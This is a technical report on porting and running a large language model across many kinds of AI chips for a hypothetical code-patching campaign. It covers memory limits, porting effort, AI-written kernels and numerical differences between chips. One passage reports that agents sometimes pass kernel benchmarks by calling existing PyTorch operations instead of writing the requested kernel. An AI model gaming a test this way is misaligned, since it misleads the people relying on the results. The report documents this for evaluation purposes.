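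Spreading the model over the scale-out network preserves its quality but makes it slower. A GPU in a GB200 rack can send 900 GB per second over NVLink but only 50 GB per second through its network card. How much the slower link matters depends on how operators divide the model. If each of four H100 servers holds a quarter of the layers, each token needs only three transfers between servers, each of perhaps a few tens of kilobytes. Every token still has to pass through the servers in turn, so operators need to rotate between several groups of users to keep all four servers busy.

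Dividing the experts among servers creates much more traffic. Suppose the model represents each token as 7,000 numbers and sends them to 8 experts in each of 60 layers, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

7,000 × 8 × 3 × 60 ≈ 10 million bytes per token

For a GPU decoding for 32 users, this traffic would take about 6.5 milliseconds per step over the network card and 0.4 milliseconds over NVLink. An agent that writes 30 tokens per second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so the slower link would be fast enough. At 150 tokens per second, the network card would take up nearly all the time available for each token. The lower speed would probably be enough for a patching campaign. The calculation leaves out the fixed delay on each exchange, which adds up over 60 layers.

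Measured penalties for older chips can be much larger. AA-AgentPerf, a 2026 benchmark, counts how many coding agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for output speed and time to the first token. Nvidia reports that, under one set of these targets, a GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI lists a B300 at twice the power of an H100-class chip and about 2.5 times its compute, so the gap is about 16-fold per H100-equivalent. This is Nvidia's best case, and it combines the effects of memory, links, formats and software. The gap would probably be smaller at slower speeds, where the older chips could serve more users at once.

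The same thing is now happening to the GB300. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on agentic work. This is a strong reason to buy new chips when power is scarce, but the installed ones are still useful. A GB300 rack can hold the hypothetical model with 18 TB to spare.

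Smaller models avoid most of these problems. A single H100 or A100 server has 640 GB of memory, which is enough for 500 billion weights at 8 bits with 140 GB left over. Good software can help too. In doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the company's code-optimisation system, Maxwell, tuned B200s to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of DeepSeek's smaller models. Peak throughput was three times vLLM's, and the B200s beat every comparable published result for GB300s. Equally careful tuning might also improve the GB300 results, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of software than of which chip is better.

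Older chips already do this kind of work. Amazon ran a shopping assistant on more than 80,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia2 chips during its 2024 Prime Day sale, according to SemiAnalysis, and used the same chips for fraud detection. Organisers of a patching campaign could use such chips to rank files by how likely they are to contain flaws, remove duplicate reports and draft routine patches. However, a smaller model may miss flaws that a stronger one would catch. Tests can weed out its false alarms, but they can't reveal flaws it never reported. Organisers could reduce this risk by using the smaller model to set the order in which the stronger one reads the code, without letting it exclude any code.

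### How much of the installed base is too old or too small

Epoch AI's sales table covers chips delivered up to late 2025 and, with the later correction to Trainium2, totals about 17.3 million H100-equivalents. The oldest group provides about 1.2 million of these, or 7%. It consists of the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800; TPU v4 and v5e; Trainium1 and Inferentia; AMD's MI250X; and Huawei's Ascend 910B. An owner could still fit a very large model on many of these chips by linking enough of them, but they would be so slow or awkward to use that the engineering would rarely be worthwhile in an emergency. Few are still being sold, so they make up only about 3% of today's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents.

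A larger group of chips is recent enough but comes in small domains. The next table lists the chips that could not hold the hypothetical model at 8 bits within one domain and would need compression or the slower network.

| Chips | H100-equivalents, late 2025 (millions) | Share, late 2025 | Share of about 40 million now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.6 | 27% | 12% |
| AMD MI300 series | 0.9 | 5% | 2% |
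| B200 and Trainium2 in small servers | 0 to 5.0 | 0 to 29% | 0 to 12% |
| Total | 5.5 to 10.5 | 32 to 61% | 14 to 26% |

The last row of chips has a wide range because Epoch AI's table doesn't separate B200s in eight-GPU servers from those in 72-GPU racks, or small Trainium2 servers from large ones. At 4 bits, the model would fit in a single B200 server, a standard Trainium2 server or a server of eight MI300Xs. Only the Hopper GPUs, about 12% of today's compute, would be too small. The current shares are based on the assumption that nearly all the chips added in 2026 came in large enough domains, so any B200s sold in small servers this year would raise the 8-bit figure.

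The estimate that the oldest chips provide only a small share of today's compute is fairly reliable, though the chip counts behind it are uncertain. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures. Its counts include retired chips, which overstates the oldest chips' share, but leave out Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and most other makers' chips sold before 2024, which understates it. Even if the true amount were double the estimate, the oldest chips would make up only about 6% of today's compute.

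The size of the model matters more. A model with 10 trillion weights would need 10 TB at 8 bits per weight, too much for a B300 server, the larger Trainium2 server or a TPU v6e pod. A GB200 rack could hold it with 3.4 TB left for conversations. At 4 bits, the weights would take about 5.5 TB, which would fit in the v6e pod and barely fit in the larger Trainium2 server. No eight-GPU server in the table could hold half of them.

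## Moving a model from one chip's software to another's

A chip with enough memory for a model still needs software that can run the model. Suppose a developer wrote the hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights in PyTorch for Nvidia GPUs, and copies must now run on AMD GPUs, TPUs and Trainium for a patching campaign. Copying the weights takes minutes, but porting the model, which means making it run correctly and fast on an unfamiliar chip, can take from hours to months. The time depends mainly on how well the new chip's software already supports models of the same design.

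### The steps of a port

Engineers begin with the framework code. PyTorch programs often contain direct calls to Nvidia's tools, or depend on old versions of libraries that don't support the new chip. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move ten small research projects from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. GPU-specific calls contributed to 8 of the 53 failed attempts and outdated libraries to 7. These faults usually stop the program with an error message, so they are fairly quick to find and fix.

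Moving from Nvidia to AMD is easier, since tools can translate much of the CUDA code automatically. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses AI agents to do the rest. The agents compile the translated code, read the error messages and make corrections until the build succeeds. When an Nvidia library has no AMD counterpart, they can write a small substitute.

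The next step is to compile the model. PyTorch/XLA, the older route from PyTorch to TPUs, records a series of operations and compiles them together. It may have to recompile them each time the size of the data changes from one step to the next. Problems of this kind were the most common cause of failure in the ten projects, accounting for 13 failures in seven of them. None of the 13 produced an error message. The programs kept running, sometimes with steps that took tens of times longer than they should have. Because prompts to a language model vary in length, engineers usually pad them to a few fixed sizes that the compiler can prepare for in advance.

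Compilers can generate kernels for simple operations, but engineers usually write the most demanding ones by hand. In a large language model, these include kernels for attention over a long key-value cache, multiplication with compressed weights, and routing tokens to experts. If the new chip has no kernel for an operation, the software may run it on the server's CPU, which is much slower, or fail to run the model.

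Meta met this problem with its ad-ranking models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta engineers, reports that one missing operation could keep an entire model off a new accelerator. Missing operations could instead run on separate servers, but for one model on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator, this raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Writing and optimising a kernel for one platform took an expert two to eight weeks.

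Engineers also have to choose a new parallel layout, which is how the model is divided among chips. A model with 384 experts in each layer fits evenly on a block of 64 TPUs, with six experts per chip. On a rack of 72 GPUs, the average is five and a third per chip, so some GPUs hold more experts than others unless engineers duplicate the busiest ones. Memory and link speed matter too. AMD's MI350X has 288 GB of memory against the B200's 180 GB, but its links within a server are slower, at 538 GB per second against 900. Meta used the extra memory to process larger batches and store intermediate results it would otherwise have recomputed. Together with changes to the layout, this made training 20% faster.

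Serving software such as vLLM and SGLang can save much of the work of porting a model because it already supports chips from several makers. A new model that resembles an older one may need little extra code. A port can still pass a first demonstration and fail on more demanding workloads, as Kimi K3's port to AMD's MI355X did when agent sessions grew long.

Testing a port requires a reference run on the original chip. Sun and colleagues found tests by the original authors in only 7 of the 148 research projects they considered. Results from different chips cannot be expected to match exactly, so someone must decide how large a difference to accept. The agent was told to stop and ask for a decision if early results on the GPU and TPU differed by more than a set amount. It stopped seven times for this reason, but only one of the differences came from a fault in the port. In another case, it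 stopped because the TPU run did better than the GPU run. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but could let through ports that run without errors and give worse results.

The last step is tuning, in which engineers measure where the chip loses time, change the code and measure again. Tuning can continue indefinitely, but the early gains can be quick. In one of the ten projects, the agent estimated that a full run would take 14.4 hours, and its optimisations cut the estimate to four hours.

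Across the ten projects, the agent needed a median of 1.9 hours and about $10 in tokens, not counting time spent waiting for people or machines. Eight ports preserved the project's key result, and three of those also trained faster and more cheaply than the original did on its GPU. But people had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project. The projects were also tiny by the standards of a patching campaign, since each experiment had to fit on a single TPU with 16 GB of memory.

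Moving a production system takes much longer. Meta began using AMD GPUs for inference in 2024, and its first account of training on them at production scale, by Zhang and colleagues, was published in October 2026. Training needs additional kernels for the backward pass. It also has to run well for a constant stream of new experiments, which engineers don't have time to tune one by one. A patching campaign would avoid most of these difficulties because it would be mostly inference.

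### Why a working port can be slow

A ported model works if it produces acceptable answers on the new chip, but it runs fast only if its code suits the chip's internal design well enough to keep the multipliers busy with useful arithmetic.

GPUs run small threads of computation in groups. Nvidia's groups have 32 threads and AMD's have 64, so a kernel designed around 32 can leave part of an AMD GPU idle. AMD's MI350X consists of eight smaller chips, each with its own cache. When thousands of threads try to update the same number in memory, the eight chips have to coordinate every update. Zhang and colleagues found that this could make the MI350X over ten times slower than Nvidia's B200.

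One kernel gave correct answers but ran slowly because it updated a shared number about a million times per batch. Meta's engineers cut that to about a thousand by having each block of threads add up its own total before updating the shared number. In the most demanding test, the kernel then ran more than four times faster than before and 1.75 times as fast as on a B200.

For complete models, Meta's changes improved training speed by up to 1.5 times over a direct port. The MI350X then averaged 101% of the B200's throughput across a representative set of production models. This is good evidence that AMD hardware can match Nvidia's once engineers have adapted the software, but the comparison somewhat favors AMD because Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts so that it can cool them with air, while its MI350Xs can draw 1,000 watts. The models were also recommendation systems, whose kernels are more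 varied than those of language models.

Software can make a large difference on the same chip, too. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on one TPU with both PyTorch/XLA and its successor, TorchTPU. PyTorch/XLA kept the chip busy 11% of the time and TorchTPU 88%. The training times were much closer, at 2.44 and 1.98 hours, so a busy chip isn't necessarily working efficiently.

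### Measuring portability across a pool

Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, proposed a standard way to score a program that runs on several platforms. They first measure the program's efficiency on each platform, from 0 to 1, and then take the harmonic mean:

performance portability = number of platforms ÷ sum of (1 ÷ efficiency on each platform)

If any platform can't run the program correctly, the score is zero. For three platforms with efficiencies of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is:

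3 ÷ (1/0.6 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.3) = 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43

The ordinary average is 0.47. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to poor results, so one very slow platform lowers the score sharply even if the others are fast. It represents the overall efficiency when every platform does the same amount of work. If each platform would take one hour at full efficiency, the three together would use seven machine-hours instead of three.

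The metric proposed by Pennycook and colleagues gives a program a score of zero if it fails to run on even one platform in the set. That is sensible for a program that has to run well everywhere, but too harsh for a pool. Pennycook and colleagues applied the metric to GPU-STREAM, a test of memory speed written in seven programming models and measured on 12 platforms. No version ran on all 12, so every version would have scored zero over the full set, however well it ran on the platforms that supported it.

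A pool doesn't need to give each fleet the same amount of work. In a patching campaign, the organisers could send each fleet a new task whenever it finished one, and faster fleets would simply complete more. The appropriate measure is a sum weighted by capacity:

usable share = sum of (each fleet's nominal compute × its efficiency) ÷ total nominal compute

Suppose the three efficiencies belong to fleets of 6 million, 3 million and 1 million H100-equivalents. Together the fleets do the work of 5.4 million, so the usable share is 54%. Adding a fleet of 2 million that can't run the model lowers the share to 45%, but the pool still does the same amount of work. Weighting by fleet size also helps organisers decide where to send engineers. Raising the largest fleet's efficiency from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 600,000 H100-equivalents of work, twice as much as raising the smallest fleet's from 0.3 to 0.6.

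Pennycook and colleagues distinguish two kinds of efficiency. Architectural efficiency is a program's speed as a fraction of the chip's theoretical peak, while application efficiency is its speed as a fraction of the best anyone has achieved for that job on that chip. In one of their examples, a program reaches only 16% of a platform's peak but has an application efficiency of 100%, because no known version is faster. Application efficiency is better for estimating the usable share because it counts only the loss from a poor port.

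### Which developers already run on which chips

Some developers have already done much of the work of porting their own models between chips. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips (roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents) to train and serve Claude. It also uses TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

| Developer or models | Chips in use | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Nvidia GPUs, TPUs, Trainium | over a million Trainium2 chips in April 2026 |
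| Google (Gemini) | mainly TPUs | Google owned almost 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs at the end of 2025 |
| Meta | Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs, MTIA | hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference |
| OpenAI (GPT) | mainly Nvidia GPUs | a 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD in October 2025, and its own chip, Jalapeño |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, Qwen3.5 | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | public serving software for both makers' chips |

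Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium2 made up about 90% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If any company could spread a leading model across most of the world's chips quickly, it would probably be Anthropic. Some versions of Claude may lack a tuned port for some generations of these chips, and the company says only that it spreads its workloads "across a range of chips". Claude is also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

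Zhang and colleagues report that models able to run on AMD GPUs make up more than 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. Many of these are recommendation models, which can't search code for flaws, but the engineers, kernels and testing tools behind them would help with a language model. Meta has also trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 AMD MI350Xs.

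Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to port, since anyone can obtain the weights and the code that runs them. They also run on Chinese hardware. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) describes a system at the online retailer JD.com that uses language models to help manage its catalogue. The system processes hundreds of millions of item updates a day on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Google and Amazon are also trying to get more people to use their chips. Google sells Ironwood TPUs and joined Meta in making TorchTPU open source in October 2026. In the GPT-2 test by Sun and colleagues, the agent's port to TorchTPU left the original files unchanged and needed only 28 lines of new executable code, compared with 68 for the PyTorch/XLA version. Even with TorchTPU, older libraries failed to recognise the TPU and silently put the model on the server's ordinary processor until the agent noticed.

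Amazon's largest Trainium commitment comes from Anthropic, which agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. The agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations. One very large customer can pay for excellent software, but its private kernels don't automatically help anyone else. Selling to many customers would help more with pooling because it would create public demand for shared tools, and more engineers would learn to use them. It would also spread the chips among more owners, each with its own setup.

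### How much of the porting AI can do

AI has reduced the work of porting so much that even estimates from 2024 are poor guides. The strongest evidence comes from Meta's KernelEvolve, a system described in the paper of the same name. It has a language model write a kernel, tests it on the chip and uses the results to guide the next attempt, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. It produced correct versions of all 160 of the standard PyTorch operations tested, on each of three hardware platforms. It took hours to do work that had taken experts weeks.

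Kernels from the system ran between 1.2 and 17 times as fast as PyTorch's versions on Meta's production tasks. The larger speedups partly reflect weak baselines. For one operation common in Meta's models, the AI-written kernel was 6.5 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version on MTIA, where existing software was immature, and 2.3 times as fast on an H100. Compared with a well-known faster workaround, it was only 1.6 times as fast on the H100 and 6% faster on the MI350X.

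Meta tuned that kernel for the data sizes it uses most. On a much larger size, the kernel took about twice as long as the workaround, so Meta keeps the chipmaker's kernels available and switches to them whenever they are faster. A campaign that tuned kernels for short prompts and then ran long agent sessions could run into the same problem.

Comparisons with expert code are also encouraging. Zhang and colleagues applied a related system to dozens of kernels on AMD GPUs. It succeeded more than 80% of the time and came close to expert performance in about a tenth of the development time. One kernel went from half the speed of the B200 version to 15–20% faster than it, which sped up training of the whole model by 25%. *KForge* (2026) describes agents that write kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips. On a B200, they made OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, run faster than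 it does on TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's optimised serving software.

Newer models are better still. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the company's Fable model wrote a single kernel that handles all the work for each token and ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 14.4 times. The test used one Nvidia workstation GPU, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable would do on a chip with less public code to learn from.

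Performance on such chips is the main weakness in the evidence. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested agents on Nvidia GPUs and five other platforms, including chips from the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced correct kernels 83–96% of the time and was not clearly more reliable on Nvidia. But its kernels ran at 0.86 times the speed of the reference versions on Nvidia and 0.18 times on the worst platform. The work took nine hours on Nvidia and 15 to 18 hours on the other platforms, where it also used up to twice as many tokens.

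The hardest kernels are the ones a large language model needs most. In one part of that benchmark, all four agent setups failed on the same 20 of the 210 operations. Thirteen of these came from vLLM, including paged attention (which reads a key-value cache scattered through memory), multiplication with compressed weights, and the routing of tokens to experts. The strongest model tested was Opus 4.6, and later models may be able to solve some of the 20. A company running an open-weight model can often use the chipmaker's existing versions of these kernels, but a company with an unusual private model design may have none available.

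Agents also depend heavily on being able to test their work. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on kernels for Amazon's chips. The model passed 77% of 150 tasks when it could compile, check and correct its code, but only 6% when it had to answer in one try without tools. *KernelBenchX* (2026) reports much lower results even on Nvidia GPUs, where the best of five methods was correct 31% of the time. With one method, 64% of the kernels compiled but only 11% gave correct answers. Scores therefore depend heavily on the model, the tools and the choice of tasks, and compiling successfully is weak evidence that a kernel works.

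Some agents pass kernel-writing tests without writing the kernel in the requested language. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes its tasks from records of real services on more than 10,000 accelerators. One model, Qwen3.7-Max, gave correct results on 85% of tasks, but only 44% of its solutions used the requested language. Models could pass by using PyTorch's existing operations instead, which may be slow or unavailable on a new chip.

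METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested them on broader optimisation work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot only compared the two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI, and it didn't test porting.

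All this supports the claim that AI removes most of the labour of converting code and writing kernels. According to a study that Sun and colleagues cite, Google's agents moved production models from its older framework, TensorFlow, to JAX 6.4 to 8 times as fast as engineers did by hand. It is less certain that AI removes most of the labour of a complete port. If code and kernels made up 70% of the work and AI did them eight times as fast, the whole port would still take 39% of the original time. The other 30% of the work would be full-scale tests, the parallel layout and decisions about which differences to accept. Agents can help with those too, but they need access to the actual chips, and the tests take just as long to run whoever wrote the code.

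### What a port could achieve in days

The documented cases allow rough estimates for a port that starts in a crisis, with capable agents, experienced engineers and enough chips for testing.

| Starting point | Probably possible within days | Likely to take weeks or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between generations of Nvidia GPU | reliable service | kernels that make full use of a new number format |
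| Open-weight model of a familiar design, Nvidia to AMD | working service, with some failures in long sessions | speed close to the chip's best |
| Open-weight model of a familiar design, Nvidia to TPU or Trainium | slow but working service | tuned kernels and layout |
| Private model with unusual kernels, to a new software stack | a small test version | reliable service across a large fleet |

Organisers could start using a fleet before they had a fast port. They could run a slow but correct version on most of the chips while agents tuned a copy on a few servers, then install each improvement once it passed the tests. On a fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents, a port that reached 20% of the best possible speed would do the work of 1 million. Each further ten percentage points would add 500,000, so tuning would remain worthwhile for a long time.

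Preparation could cut much of this work to hours. The most valuable step would be to keep a working port of at least one strong model on every large fleet and retest it after each change to the model or software. A port soon becomes outdated. KernelEvolve notes that new hardware generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and make earlier optimisations obsolete.

Developers could also save reference answers from the original chip, including complete agent sessions as long as a patching campaign would require. Otherwise, engineers would have to create a standard for comparison while porting the model. The kernels for attention, compressed weights and expert routing should come first, because agents have the most trouble with them. Each fleet needs a full server or rack for rehearsals, because tests on a single chip can't reveal faults in the parallel layout. Sun and colleagues found one port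 that worked on one TPU but trained a less accurate model on four.

An owner whose chips can't yet run the campaign's preferred model could start with an open-weight model that those chips already support. The open-weight model might find fewer flaws, but the owner could use it to check code from the first day and switch to the preferred model once the port was ready.

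## Whether a model gives the same answers on different chips

A fast, stable port can still give different answers from the original, because two types of chip rarely do a model's arithmetic exactly the same way. How much this matters depends on how closely the copies of the model need to agree. Their output is identical if the same prompt always produces the same tokens. It is statistically equivalent if individual answers may differ but each possible answer has the same probability on both chips. It is equally good if the copies succeed at a task equally often, even if they use different approaches.

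A patching campaign would need different standards for different tasks:

| Task | Agreement needed between chips |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and proving it with a test | Equally good output |
| Choosing which code a stronger model reads first | Equally good output, with a similar rate of missed flaws |
| Refusing harmful requests, or flagging agents whose behaviour passes a suspicion threshold | Statistically equivalent output |
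| Replaying a failed agent session to find the cause | Identical output, so engineers should use the original type of chip |
| Reinforcement learning that generates attempts on one system and trains on another | Nearly identical probabilities for each token |

### Why chips disagree

Chips store fractional numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic:

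(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of this size are 8 apart. The chip therefore rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is typically the sum of thousands of products. One kernel may add them to a single running total, while another sums them in blocks and then adds the block totals. Engineers choose the order that suits the chip, so kernels for different chips often add in different orders, which can produce different rounding errors. These errors are larger in BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models. BF16 stores 7 bits of each number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32, so a single rounding error can be about 65,000 times as large as in FP32.

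The multiplier circuits also differ, even within one company's range. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, cite earlier tests showing that Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 keep 24, 25 and 26 bits when adding products. AMD's MI100 adds FP16 products exactly in groups of four and BF16 products in groups of two, rounding once per group. The MI100 also handles extremely small FP16 numbers that its successors, the MI210 and MI250, can't.

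Chipmakers don't document these details, so Khattak and colleagues inferred them by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers. Their software models of three AMD generations matched the hardware bit for bit on 10 million sets of random inputs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, a related paper from 2025, covers eleven Nvidia GPUs. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make the matrix circuits of different devices agree exactly. Operators could avoid those circuits, but they would lose most of the chips' speed.

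### How a rounding error changes an answer

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should in theory produce the same answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding can prevent this. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged from that word on. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can also change which of two experts the router selects, which changes the calculation more abruptly.

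A single type of chip can produce such differences too. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model, given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because batch sizes rise and fall with demand, and kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes.

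### How much the quality changes

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on two types of Nvidia GPU, varying the number of GPUs and the batch size to give 12 combinations. When one of the models ran in BF16, over 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems differed between at least two combinations. When it ran in FP32, only 2.2% did.

Accuracy changed much less than the text. For the same model in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was about 1 percentage point on the mathematics set and 9 points on AIME, a harder competition with only 30 problems. The share of heads in 30 coin flips would vary by about the same amount, so the 9 points are poor evidence that the model is worse on one of the GPUs. When Yuan and colleagues instead sampled tokens at random according to the models' probabilities and averaged 64 attempts per problem,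 the standard deviation across combinations fell below 1 point for all four models.

Accuracy also differed little between Nvidia and AMD chips in a direct comparison. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used vLLM to run the same models on Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3. Across seven models, accuracy on the H200 and MI300X differed by an average of 0.58 points and never by more than 0.94. Roig also tested the effect of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, on six of these models and found that changing it had a larger effect than changing the chip. The test measured answers to questions about documents rather than long coding sessions. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses.

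DeepSeek V3.1 was the exception. It was 2 to 3 points less accurate on the MI300X, where it invented answers to 14.4% of the questions designed to test for fabrication, compared with 6.4–8.4% on the H200. Roig suspects that software caused the difference, because the AMD servers ran a version of vLLM that was about two months older.

Software can cause large differences even on the same chip. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on one H100 with six serving programs, keeping the weights, prompts and 16-bit precision the same. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Excluding Ollama, the gap between the best and worst programs was about 5 points. A larger model varied by less than 0.1 points on the same test. Pape and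 colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to each program's default settings, which engineers can correct.

### Anthropic's three faults in August 2025

Anthropic aims for the same quality from Claude on all three chip families it uses. Its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

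The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version with a longer context window. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made the fault much more common, and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Differences between chips did not cause this fault, which could have happened in a fleet with only one type of chip.

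The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured a performance optimisation on TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Any platform can be misconfigured, but each additional type of chip needs its own optimisations, which adds more settings to get wrong.

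The third fault came directly from the TPU's hardware and compiler. Claude picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, usually those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Finding them exactly requires sorting scores spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method.

The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processors work in FP32, and the XLA compiler converted some operations to FP32 for speed. As a result, two steps of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper fault that made the approximate method return completely wrong results for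 certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic rolled back the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to an exact method and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

Finding the faults took weeks for several reasons. Anthropic's tests missed them, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce because it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

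In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*, Roune, who led software for Google's third-generation TPU, calls such intermittent errors the worst kind because they can escape testing and do damage for a long time. Roune also considers XLA the best-tested AI compiler, so newer software stacks probably contain more faults of this kind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who asked, after the postmortem, whether using three platforms was worth the trouble. Anthropic's later commitments to Trainium suggest that the company thought it was.

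### What reproducible inference costs

Engineers can make answers reproducible on one type of chip by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. When Thinking Machines used kernels that did this, all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate test on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first reproducible version, which an improved attention kernel cut to 42. At 42 seconds, a fleet would do 38% less work in the same time. These figures date from September 2025 and came from lightly optimised kernels, so the current slowdown is probably smaller. The method doesn't make different types of chip give the same answers.

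Higher precision makes disagreements rarer on any chip. Yuan and colleagues report that running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and expands them to FP32 just before each multiplication, so the multiplications still run at the slower FP32 rate. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between setups, and the model used 34% less memory than in full FP32.

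*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute, recalculating only the model's last layer in FP32, and only when the leading candidates for the next token have similar scores. In tests of two small models on three types of Nvidia GPU, this raised the share of answers that matched exactly between number formats by 3 to 22 percentage points. The method helps with debugging but falls far short of guaranteeing identical answers.

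### Reinforcement learning needs closer agreement

Small differences are a much bigger problem in reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers usually generate the attempts with fast inference software and calculate the changes to the weights with separate training software. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two programs load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same token, because their kernels, summation orders and precision differ. The training software therefore adjusts the model using attempts from what is effectively a slightly different model.

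Small differences can compound over a long answer. If the training software gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the inference software did, it would give a 1,000-token answer a probability 2.7 times as high. In practice, many of the differences cancel out.

Thinking Machines trained a model with about 8 billion weights on mathematics problems in three ways. With no correction, its scores collapsed partway through training. When the engineers weighted each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, training stayed stable, although the gap between the probabilities, measured by KL divergence, stayed at about 0.001 with occasional spikes. When they made the two programs agree bit for bit, the gap was zero and training was stable without correction.

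*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that using FP16 instead of BF16 virtually eliminates the mismatch between training and inference. FP16 stores three more bits of each number's fraction, which makes rounding errors eight times smaller. However, its largest value is 65,504, compared with more than 10³⁸ for BF16, so engineers have to guard against numbers that grow too large. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes another remedy for mixture-of-experts models, in which the inference software records which experts it used and the training software uses the same ones.

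A patching campaign would face this problem only if it trained a model for the task. If it then generated attempts on TPUs and trained on GPUs, there would be hardware differences as well as software ones. Weighting the tokens could in principle correct for both if they stayed small.

### Repeating quality and safety tests on each type of chip

A test result applies to a model together with the chip and software that ran it. Organisers should therefore repeat quality and safety tests on every type of chip, and again after each important software change.

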